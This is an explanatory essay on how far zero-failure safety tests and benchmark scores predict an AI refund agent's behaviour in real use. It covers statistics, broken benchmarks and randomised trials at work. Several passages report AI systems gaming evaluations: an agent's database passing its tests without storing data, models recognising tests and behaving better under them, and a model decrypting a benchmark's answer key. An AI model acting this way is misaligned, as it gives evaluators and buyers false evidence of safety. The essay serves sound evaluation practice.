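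A single failure in the 100 tests would raise the bound to 4.7%. The vendor would probably fix the fault and test again, and the count would have to restart. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in the fix seems to be a long run without failures afterwards. The count also has to restart when a vendor replaces an agent's model or rewrites its prompt.

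Littlewood and Strigini also argue that if a program has run for some period without failing, and an observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it runs for another period of the same length without failing is one half. For requests instead of hours, the chance of k more passes after n passes is n/(n + k). After 100 passes, the refund agent therefore has an even chance of handling all of the next 100 forbidden requests correctly, and a 10% chance of handling all of the next 900 correctly.

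### Versions of the same request

The 3.0% bound is valid only if the 100 tests are independent, but they are 20 requests in five versions each. If the agent accepts a customer's story about a late delivery, it will probably accept the same story in other words. If the five versions of a request always pass or fail together, the 100 tests are equivalent to only 20, and the bound rises to 13.9%.

Most cases lie in between. Let ρ be the correlation between versions of the same request, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree. With n tests in groups of m, the effective number of independent tests is

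n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Correlation among five versions makes the variance 1 + 4ρ times as large as it would be for independent tests, so evaluators need that many times as many tests for the same precision. For a run with no failures it is an approximation, but it is exact when ρ is 0 or 1. The vendor's 100 tests give these bounds:

| Correlation ρ | Effective tests | 95% bound |
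|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 0.2 | 56 | 5.2% |
| 0.6 | 29 | 9.7% |
| 1 | 20 | 13.9% |

Evaluators can't estimate ρ from the safety tests, because every version of every request passed. They need tests with some failures, such as the vendor's altered requests. GPT-6 Astra's repeated runs in the study by Koc and colleagues imply a correlation of about 0.6 between attempts at the same task. This is only a rough guide, because the runs repeated identical tasks rather than reworded ones, and they produced ordinary failures rather than safety failures.

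When results for reworded versions of the same request have a correlation of 0.6, adding more versions provides almost no new information. Twenty requests with 300 versions each would make 6,000 tests, equivalent to about 33 independent ones. A vendor that can run only 100 safety tests should write 100 different requests.

Different requests can also fail together. Littlewood and Strigini discuss systems that combine several versions of a program, each written by a separate team, so that one version can be right where another is wrong. The versions still tend to fail on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are hard for every team. If the vendor's 20 requests concern only four of the shop's refund rules, and an agent that misunderstands a rule fails every request about it, the 20 requests count as only four independent tests and the bound is 53%.

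### Requests unlike the tests

The bound covers only requests like those in the tests. Zhu and colleagues, who separated tests of models from tests of complete agents, compare benchmark results to wind tunnel measurements. Those measurements hold for the airflow in the tunnel, but not necessarily for conditions engineers haven't tried.

Suppose 90% of the shop's forbidden requests resemble the tests, and the vendor has run 299 independent tests without a failure, enough to bound the failure rate on such requests at 1%. The tests put no limit on the failure rate for the other 10%. In the worst case the agent fails all of them, so the overall guarantee is

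0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 100% = 10.9%

More tests of the same kind would barely improve this guarantee. Even if the agent never failed on the familiar 90% of requests, the tests could only guarantee a failure rate of at most 10%. Adding new kinds of request until the tests resemble 99% of the shop's requests would lower that limit to about 2%.

The agent is unlikely to fail on every unfamiliar request. If it failed on 5% of them, its overall failure rate would be at most 1.4%. But the vendor's test results aren't evidence for the 5%, so the shop would need some other reason to believe it. The 90% is also an estimate. If a clerk reads 100 forbidden requests from the shop's records and finds that 90 resemble the tests, the true share could be as low as 84%, and the guaranteed upper limit on the failure rate would then be about 17%.

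Engineers in other fields can often argue from severe conditions to mild ones, because a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold ten. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this seldom works for software, whose failures come from specific combinations of events that nobody thought of rather than from too much of some measurable stress. A refund agent might refuse a false claim for a £900 television but pay one for a £20 kettle because the customer used a gift card and then moved house. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, so an agent's clean record in another shop is weaker evidence than it looks.

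### Very low failure rates

Bounding the failure rate at 1% takes 299 independent passes. Each tenfold reduction in the bound takes about ten times as many, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 passes and a bound of 0.01% takes about 30,000.

If the shop wants fewer than one wrong payment a year on average from its 2,000 forbidden requests, the failure rate has to be below 0.05%, and showing this takes about 6,000 independent passes. Running them would cost only £600 at 10p per request. It would be harder to write 6,000 requests that differ in ways that matter, with the correct response to each.

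The testing needed for systems that can kill people would take impossibly long. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that civil transport aircraft have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions an hour. With 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, that rate still allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated the expected wait to see a single failure in a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. It is 1,141,550 years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

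Butler and Finelli calculate that systems that receive few inputs need less testing. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that gets one input a day needs 1.32 years of testing to meet the same standard, because it has far fewer chances to fail on each flight. An agent that handles a few dozen requests a day is closer to this case than to a flight computer that handles ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli add that testers have to check each answer, which often takes much longer than running the program.

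*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research institute RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. It starts from the death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. At 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes use for components, 64 million miles would be enough. Estimating the rate to within 20%, instead of only setting an upper limit, would take 8.8 billion miles, enough to expect 96 deaths at that rate.

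Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a self-driving car matches human drivers on that measure. Similarly, a shop can test how often its agent refunds the wrong amount, but a failure that would bankrupt the business has to be rarer than any affordable test could show.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid this problem, because testers find the common faults first. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose developers corrected each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the expected time to the next failure rose nearly fourfold, but the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

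A vendor may point to its track record instead. For an observer with no earlier opinion, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that a development method succeeds again after n successes in n attempts at (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a vendor's eight previous agents were all safe, the formula gives a 90% chance that the ninth will be too, which is useful to know but far below 99.95%.

If the shop needs a very low failure rate, it is better off following Dijkstra's advice and relying on structure. The payment software could reject any refund for an order past its deadline, whatever the agent requests. That takes a few lines of ordinary code, which a programmer can read in full and test at every boundary. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) recommends putting such hard limits outside the model, including approval thresholds and a way to reverse important actions. The agent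 can still make mistakes that the code doesn't cover, such as accepting a false claim that a kettle arrived broken.

### When a clean result is strong evidence

Passing a test is strong evidence of safety if an unsafe agent would probably have failed it. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence by dividing the probability of the result if the agent is safe by its probability if the agent is unsafe.

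Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that a safe agent pays 0.1% of forbidden requests and an unsafe one pays 5%. If the tests are too easy, the unsafe agent pays only 0.2% of them. The likelihood ratios for a clean result are:

| Tests | Safe agent passes all | Unsafe agent passes all | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent requests | 90% | 0.6% | 153 |
| 20 requests whose five versions pass or fail together | 98% | 36% | 2.7 |
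| 100 easy requests | 90% | 82% | 1.1 |

The shop multiplies its earlier odds that the agent is safe by the ratio to get its new odds. If it started with a 50% probability that the agent was safe, the 100 independent passes raise that to 99%. The 20 clustered requests raise it to 73%, and the 100 easy ones to about 52%, so passing the easy ones is almost no evidence of safety.

A few hard tests can therefore be more informative than many easy ones. If an unsafe agent would fail 30% of a set of difficult requests and a safe one 1%, passing just 20 of them gives a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 in favor of the agent being safe. Difficult requests can't be used to estimate how often the agent fails in the shop, because most of the shop's requests are easier. Evaluators need random samples to estimate the failure rate and difficult cases to find weaknesses, and they should report the two separately.

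The vendor can check whether its 100 tests are hard enough by running them on a system it expects to fail, such as an old release or the same agent without the refund policy in its prompt. If that system also issues no forbidden refund, the agent's clean result means little. An agent that refuses every refund would pass all 100 tests, so the tests should also include similar requests that deserve a refund.

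### The objection that no finite test proves anything

No number of passed tests can establish that a refund agent will never pay a forbidden refund, because the next request could always be the one that fails. Testing can prove a program correct if it accepts only a finite set of inputs and every one is tested. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* makes this point and notes that Dijkstra's own discussion allows for it. A processor that performs a billion multiplications a second could now try every input to his multiplier in about seven months. A refund agent can't be proved correct this way because it accepts any text and may answer the same message differently the next day.

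The shop doesn't need one. It has to decide whether wrong payments will cost more than the staff time the agent saves. The answer may be different at a failure rate of 3% than at 0.05%, and tests can distinguish those two rates. Anyone who thinks passes carry no weight would have to be as willing to use an untested agent as one with 6,000 independent passes. The sceptic is right to worry about the untested 10% of requests and about rare, ruinous failures, and more passes of the same kind won't remove that worry.

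### Tuning the agent to the tests

The bound also depends on the developers not having used the tests to improve the agent. Suppose the refund agent paid six of the 100 forbidden requests in its first run. The developers read those six conversations, added instructions about them to the prompt, and reran the tests with no failures. If the new instructions cover only those six cases, the agent may still pay about 6% of new forbidden requests. The agent would pass the 100 tests almost every time whether or not the fix works on new requests, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

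Developers can get a clean result by trying often enough, even without reading the failures. An agent that pays 3% of forbidden requests has a 4.8% chance of passing 100 independent tests. If a vendor tests 20 releases of this quality and sells one that passes, the chance that at least one passes is 62%, provided luck varies independently between releases. Software that writes and tests its own changes can make many more attempts. Among 1,000 versions that each pay 5% of forbidden requests, at least one will almost certainly pass all 100 tests. Reporting only the version that passed creates a bias like that from reporting only favourable kinds of perturbation.

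Lorica advises keeping some test cases out of development. As with hidden kinds of perturbation, the vendor needs a new set of cases once the developers have seen the results. The buyer should ask how many times the vendor ran the 100 safety tests before getting the clean result.

### A database that stopped storing data

A system can pass by exploiting a pattern in the tests that its developers never noticed. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version handled six times as many requests per second and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored any data. The values in the benchmark were predictable, so the program recalculated each one when the test software requested it.

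Ten million more tests from the same generator would all have passed, and the 3/n formula would have given a failure rate below one in three million. But with customers' real data, the database would have failed nearly every time. In the coverage calculation, the tests resembled almost none of the real use.

Krentsel and colleagues distinguish two faults in the tests. The database had to keep whatever values its users supplied, but this was so obvious that the researchers hadn't thought to include it in the requirements. They call this a requirement gap. The test data was also predictable, unlike real data. They call this a model gap, meaning a model of the environment rather than a language model. Random test values would have exposed this trick, but the requirement would still have been missing.

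A mathematical proof wouldn't have closed either gap, because it would have shown only that the program met the written requirements under the assumed conditions, which it already did. A second AI system that reviews the work may not help either if it reads the same incomplete requirements. Krentsel and colleagues expect people to keep discovering requirements after deployment. In one of their examples, a business doesn't realise it wants human approval until an agent has paid its first four-figure refund.

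The vendor's safety tests could contain a similar pattern. Suppose the test database dates from 2025, and every forbidden request in it concerns an order from before June. Developers who let software optimise the agent against those tests might produce one that refuses all claims on old orders and pays all claims on recent ones. It would pass every safety test and then pay forbidden claims on recent orders, such as claims for goods the customer has already used. The shop can look for such patterns by changing details that shouldn't matter, for instance by shifting all the dates by the same amount, and checking that the agent's decisions stay the same.

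### Models that recognise a test

Recent models can often tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this in *EvalDetectBench* by testing 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model questions such as whether an exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest.

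These scores measure what a model can do when someone asks. They don't show whether it behaves differently as a result, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in comparable real situations. The test checked whether agents respected warnings during long tasks. All six did worse in the test than in real use. The gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 points, according to Infobae's news report on the study, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones, the models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested.

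A model's guess about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered most. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their input. Hsu and Arnesen then varied the prompt. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the correct purpose raised the success rate substantially, and naming the incorrect one lowered it substantially. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing them.

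A pass could be misleading if the refund agent guesses wrong about what is being tested. It may refuse a forbidden refund because it takes an odd message for a test of fraud detection, then pay the same refund when a real customer asks in an ordinary way.

A small experiment with a different company's model found that mentioning a test can greatly change behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work, and the comparison used a single environment.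 The line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, which may be why it had an effect when the plain statement in Hsu and Arnesen's study did not.

Rates like these would make a clean result much weaker evidence. A model that takes the shortcut 34% of the time would have a 1.6% chance of avoiding it in ten independent runs, while one that takes it 7% of the time would have a 48% chance. Ten clean runs would be good evidence against the habit if the model didn't recognise the test, but very weak evidence if it did.

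Other studies found smaller effects. One cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) found little change in behaviour when reasoning models said they were being tested, and another cited there found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A buyer therefore can't tell from a high recognition rate how much to discount a score. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) raises this problem with the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's auditors found signs in 43% of test transcripts that awareness of the test had shaped one of the model's choices, compared with 32–36% for earlier models. According to cheema, it is hard to tell from the report whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

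Evaluators still take the problem seriously. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

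A model that recognises a benchmark may also look for the answers. The Hans India's *Claude AI Learns to Outsmart Its Own Tests, Raising Fresh Ethics Questions* describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was working on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. An oddly specific question led it to identify the benchmark, find the encrypted answer key and decrypt it. It then answered correctly without doing the research that the benchmark was meant to measure.

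More realistic tests should help. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* starts from real conversations, with identifying details removed, and has the new model continue them. The shop could do the same with old customer messages and a copy of its own order system, including the usual adverts and duplicate entries. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that even this can fail, because a model may detect inconsistencies in the simulated tools' replies. The vendor could also rerun the safety tests with a line in the prompt that states their purpose. If the results change much, the agent's behaviour depends on what it believes about the test, and the original clean record is weak evidence of how it will behave with real customers. A live trial largely avoids the problem, but the agent's mistakes then affect real customers.

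### Customers who adapt

The 3/n bound relies on the next request being like a random draw from the same source as the tests, so it doesn't cover a dishonest customer who keeps trying until something works. Suppose one forbidden request in 1,000 succeeds. Honest customers would rarely send it, but a fraudster who finds it can send it every day and tell other people, and the agent may fail on close to 100% of those requests.

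Published defences against malicious instructions have often failed against attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although almost no attacks had succeeded against most of them in the original tests.

The refund agent's clean record is not evidence that it can resist determined fraud unless the vendor's testers could change their approach after each refusal. A vendor that claims its agent resists fraud should state how long its testers tried, how much they knew about the agent, and whether they could see why it refused. Even then, a failed attempt shows only that those people didn't succeed in that time. The shop can limit its losses by capping refunds per customer in the payment software, because the cap applies whatever the customer writes to the agent.

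## Checking benchmark results against results in use

A benchmark score is a forecast of how an agent will perform in use, and a buyer can check it against actual results. The forecast can be wrong because the test passes bad work or fails good work, or because work that deserves to pass is still of little use to the people who receive it. The best evidence on both problems comes from software engineering, where many benchmark tasks come from real projects and evaluators can ask the projects' maintainers what they would accept.

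### Broken tests

SWE-Bench Pro is a set of programming tasks taken from the history of real software projects. An agent reads a description of a new feature and writes the code. It passes if hidden tests accept the feature and the existing features still work. On the 731 public tasks, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated, based on an audit, that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

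An automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. AI agents with access to each project's code ran the tests and studied the failures several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task and formed their own view before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. The other 445 tasks got neither review, so the audit can't count faults that the filter missed.

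The faults were mainly of four types, shown here with invented equivalents from a refund test:

| Fault | Effect on the score | Equivalent in a refund test |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand details that the task never specified | Lowers it | The grader rejects a correct refund because the agent's note says "money back" |
| The description leaves out something the tests require | Lowers it | The grader expects a confirmation email that nobody asked for |
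| The description points to the wrong behaviour | Lowers it | The policy allows 30 days, but the answer key uses 14 |
| The tests check too little | Raises it | The grader checks the amount but not who received it |

The engineers and the AI agents disagreed most about tests that check too little. This was the engineers' most common choice of fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

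Some faults make tasks easier and others make them harder, so nobody can correct the 80.3% by subtracting the broken tasks. If the engineers are right, 482 tasks are sound, so a model that passes 80.3%, or 587 tasks, passes at least 105 broken ones. Only about 69 tasks (9.4%) have a main fault that makes them easier, so the model also passed at least 36 whose main fault should have made them harder. It may have guessed what the hidden tests required or seen the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

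OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* recounts, but withdrew the recommendation in July. It had made the recommendation after auditing the older SWE-bench Verified and finding serious faults in 59.4% of 138 tasks. The audit covered tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, so the percentage doesn't apply to all 500 tasks in the benchmark. This selection also made the audit better at finding tests that reject good work than tests that accept bad work.

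The refund agent's vendor would make the same mistake if it reviewed only the 24 failures. The shop should also ask its clerks to read some of the 176 passes. If they read 60 and agree with every one, up to about 5% of the passes could still be wrong, by the 3/n rule.

### What project maintainers would accept

A grader can work as designed and still apply a lower standard than the people who use the result. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measured this difference for SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches, or sets of code changes, that five AI models had written for 95 tasks. The models were released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written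 each patch.

Nearly all of the 296 patches had passed the automated tests, and METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected. To check this assumption, the maintainers also reviewed 31 failed patches from 27 tasks. They would have accepted a failed patch for only one task.

Maintainers don't always agree with one another or with their own past decisions, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate would get 50%.

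After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24.2 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and that maintainers would have accepted its patches on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

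Some rejections concerned style, but others were for patches that broke other code or didn't fix the problem. The adjusted gap was 18, 23 and 43 points for the three projects, so a single correction factor wouldn't suit them all.

The adjustment is imprecise because the 68% comes from only 47 human patches and has a margin of about 13 points either way, which METR's intervals don't include. A raw 34% could therefore become anywhere from 42% to 62% after adjustment. Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers are as unpredictable about AI patches as about human ones.

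METR lists other reasons for caution. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after comments. The maintainers reviewed patches for old issues without their usual automated checks, and may have recognised some of the human patches. The study used one harness, and better prompts might have fixed many of the style problems. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The study shows that a 60% score on the benchmark didn't mean an agent could resolve 60% of a project's open issues unaided.

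### Newer models

The closest thing to a repeat with newer models comes from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that maintainers of 36 projects wrote for the company, spending more than 40 hours on each. The maintainers also listed the faults that would make them refuse a patch. A patch with any of these faults scores zero, and the rest get a weighted score for quality.

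In June 2026, the top-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. If its settings were the same throughout, it scored about 87% on the easiest 50. The 13.4% is therefore a poor forecast of how it would do on ordinary work, and none of these scores is directly comparable with METR's approval rates.

FrontierCode's standard is strict. In one published example, Opus 4.8 wrote code that printed the right warnings, but it failed because a later change could have separated the first line of a warning from the rest. A maintainer has good reason to care about that, though the program's user would see no difference. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition later began giving a score of zero to runs that consulted sources containing the solution, and has since released version 2.0, so the June scores are out of date.

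Epoch tested six newer models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. Epoch is a small employer with unusual work, but this is a recent case in which top benchmark scores did not predict acceptable work.

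METR's data cover five models and 95 tasks, and METR considers its evidence on trends weak. The blog Entropic Thoughts therefore went too far in concluding, from curves fitted to METR's results, that models hadn't become better at programming for over a year.

### Tests built from a company's own work

Evaluators can narrow the gap between benchmark results and results in use by starting from work that companies already give to agents. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 94 tasks from seven companies that use agents in their main business. The tasks kept their vague instructions and scattered documents, and experts in each field helped decide what counted as good work. The researchers tested 14 combinations of six models and four commercial products, such as Claude Code.

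The best combination in AlphaEval scored 64.41 out of 100. Average scores ranged from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources, so a company choosing an agent to screen job applicants would learn little from the overall figure. The scores measure quality against a mixture of criteria, so 64.41 doesn't mean the agent finished 64% of the tasks. AlphaEval's tasks resemble the companies' work more closely than those in most benchmarks, but the score comes from a grader, not from what happened when somebody used the output.

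Few companies seem able to make that comparison themselves. The same researchers surveyed 27 companies that sell AI products, and 63% had little confidence that a model update improved their product.

### Deployments that disappointed

Mondal and Bhardwaj sort their 28 cases into three kinds of failure. In the first, which they call proxy displacement, evaluators measure something convenient instead of what matters. For example, a widely used American health algorithm predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs. Black patients with the same risk score as white patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses.

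"Temporal collapse" means treating performance on the day as lasting ability. For example, students may finish more programming exercises with an assistant yet be no better at programming without it. "Distributional concealment" means that an average hides failures among some groups, as with the dialect gap in the simulated-customer studies.

All three could affect the refund agent. The vendor might count closed tickets instead of correct refunds. Clerks who rarely decide a case themselves might become worse at catching the agent's errors. And a high average might hide poor results for customers who write in a second language.

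Mondal and Bhardwaj's review can't show how often benchmarks mislead, because it includes only cases in which a good score came with a poor result. It gives no rule for choosing the cases, and it gives their number as 28, 25 and 24 in different places. Several cases involve older prediction software rather than generative AI, and a few are only plausible concerns. For example, the entry on AI summaries rests on research about human memory, not on a deployment.

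### Trials at work

A randomised trial can measure the benefit that a benchmark only suggests. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers list tasks from projects they had worked on for years, then randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Before starting, the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, according to Davison's IBM article *Does AI really make coding faster?*. Afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The best models of the time could complete 40–52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified by themselves, so a manager who relied on the benchmark would have expected AI to save time.

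METR (2026) later published results from a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR doesn't trust these estimates, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI, and some refused to join the study. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done that way. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task took. AI would probably have helped most on the missing tasks, so METR thinks the true saving was larger but can't say by how much.

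A newer design gives everyone the same task, so nobody can hold back an inconvenient one. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast. But the pilot covers only one task, and because it compares two models, it doesn't show how much time either saves over working without AI.

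The trials suggest that the shop should time the work rather than ask clerks whether the agent saves them time, since the developers in the first trial were wrong even about the direction of the effect. The shop should also include every incoming request in the random draw, because clerks who choose which requests to enter will choose the ones that suit their opinion of the agent.

### Checking the refund agent in the shop

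The easiest check is to replay 100 old requests on a copy of the order system as it stood at the time, and compare the agent's decisions with the recorded ones. Since the records contain mistakes and judgement calls, a second clerk should decide the same cases without seeing the outcome. If the clerk agrees with the record in 90 cases and the agent in 81, the agent reaches 81/90, or 90%, of the clerk's rate of agreement, using METR's calculation. Replaying can't test conversation, because the record contains no answer if the agent asks a customer something that the original clerk didn't.

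The shop can also run the agent in parallel on new requests. The agent proposes a decision, staff handle the request as usual, and no proposal reaches a customer. This tests the agent on the shop's current mix of requests and its real order system, so the results can be compared with the vendor's forecast. The vendor's test predicted 94% on simple returns and 70% on complicated ones. Suppose the agent's proposals are right for 92 of 100 simple returns and 51 of 100 complicated ones. The forecast was close for simple returns but about 19 points too high for complicated ones, a gap too large to be luck. Parallel running can't show how customers would have answered the agent, or whether it would have paid someone twice when the payment system stalled.

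Only a randomised comparison shows whether the shop is better off with the agent. The shop randomly assigns some customers to the agent and the rest to the current web form and staff. Assigning customers rather than individual requests prevents one person from getting both. The shop should count each request in the customer's assigned group, even if the agent passes it to a clerk. Otherwise the agent would look better whenever it handed over a difficult case.

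A staged release limits the damage an agent can do while the shop learns how well it works. The agent might handle 10% of requests at first, then 30%, then all of them. The shop moves to the next stage only if the agent's record stays acceptable. It should choose the stopping rule before it starts, because a manager who has already paid for the agent can explain away almost any single mistake. It should also keep some customers on the old process at each stage before the last, because without a comparison group it can't separate the agent's effect from seasonal changes.

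After release, the shop needs to record the agent's version, the conversation and the harm for each incident. These records can reveal failures too rare for a trial of practical size to catch. They don't give a failure rate, though, because many failures go unreported. A customer refunded £50 too much, for example, is less likely to complain than one refunded too little. A clerk should therefore also check a random sample of completed refunds every week. Mondal and Bhardwaj point out that monitoring finds harm only after it has happened, and may not show whether the cause was the model, the staff or the way they worked together.

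### How large a trial the shop needs

In the earlier comparison, the form and staff made three mistakes in 200 requests (1.5%), and the process with the refund agent made 11 (5.5%). To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two mistake rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

requests. If the shop receives 40 a day and sends half to each group, this gives:

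| Mistakes now | Mistakes with the agent | Requests per group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 5.5% | 330 | 17 days |
| 1.5% | 3.5% | 950 | 7 weeks |
| 1.5% | 2.5% | 3,070 | 5 months |

The shop should decide how small a difference matters before it picks a row. Under the earlier assumptions, the saving in staff time would cover additional mistakes costing up to about £11 each. If mistakes usually cost much less than that, the first row is enough.

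A clerk would need to check all 660 cases in both groups for mistakes, without knowing who handled them. At two minutes a case, this would take 22 hours and cost £330 at £15 an hour. If the 5.5% figure is right, about 13 more customers will suffer a mistake during the trial than if the shop had kept its existing process.

For a staged release, the shop could check each of the agent's first 100 cases and stop the agent at the tenth mistake it didn't notice itself. The vendor's figures imply that 5% of cases have such a mistake. At that rate, the rule would stop a satisfactory agent about 3% of the time. If the true rate is 15%, the rule would stop the agent about 94% of the time, typically after about 67 cases. At four requests a day, 100 cases would take 25 days, plus time for late complaints to arrive.

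The rule does not protect against rare, expensive failures. The shop could also block the release after a single forbidden refund above £200, but the limit in the payment software matters more.

### Why run benchmarks at all

Running the vendor's 200 requests on five competing agents would cost about £100 at 10p a request and harm no customers. Five randomised trials of the size above would take 12 weeks and cause about 65 extra mistakes if the agents were all like the refund agent. It makes more sense to use the benchmark to narrow the five candidates to one or two, and run trials only on those.

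Using a benchmark to shortlist agents works only if it ranks them roughly as real use would. METR's study gives some evidence on this. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each of five models could complete half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first both by automated tests, at about 50 minutes, and by maintainers' reviews, at about 8 minutes. GPT-5 came second by the tests, at 39 minutes, but tied for last by the reviews, at 2 minutes. These estimates are rough, particularly those from the reviews, but they suggest keeping two or three candidates on the shortlist instead of only the top scorer.

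A benchmark can also test events that a trial would rarely include. If the shop's payment system fails to reply to three payments in 1,000, a trial that gives the agent 330 requests would include about one such failure. Before the agent handles real money, the vendor can simulate 200 of these failures in an afternoon and count how often the agent pays twice.
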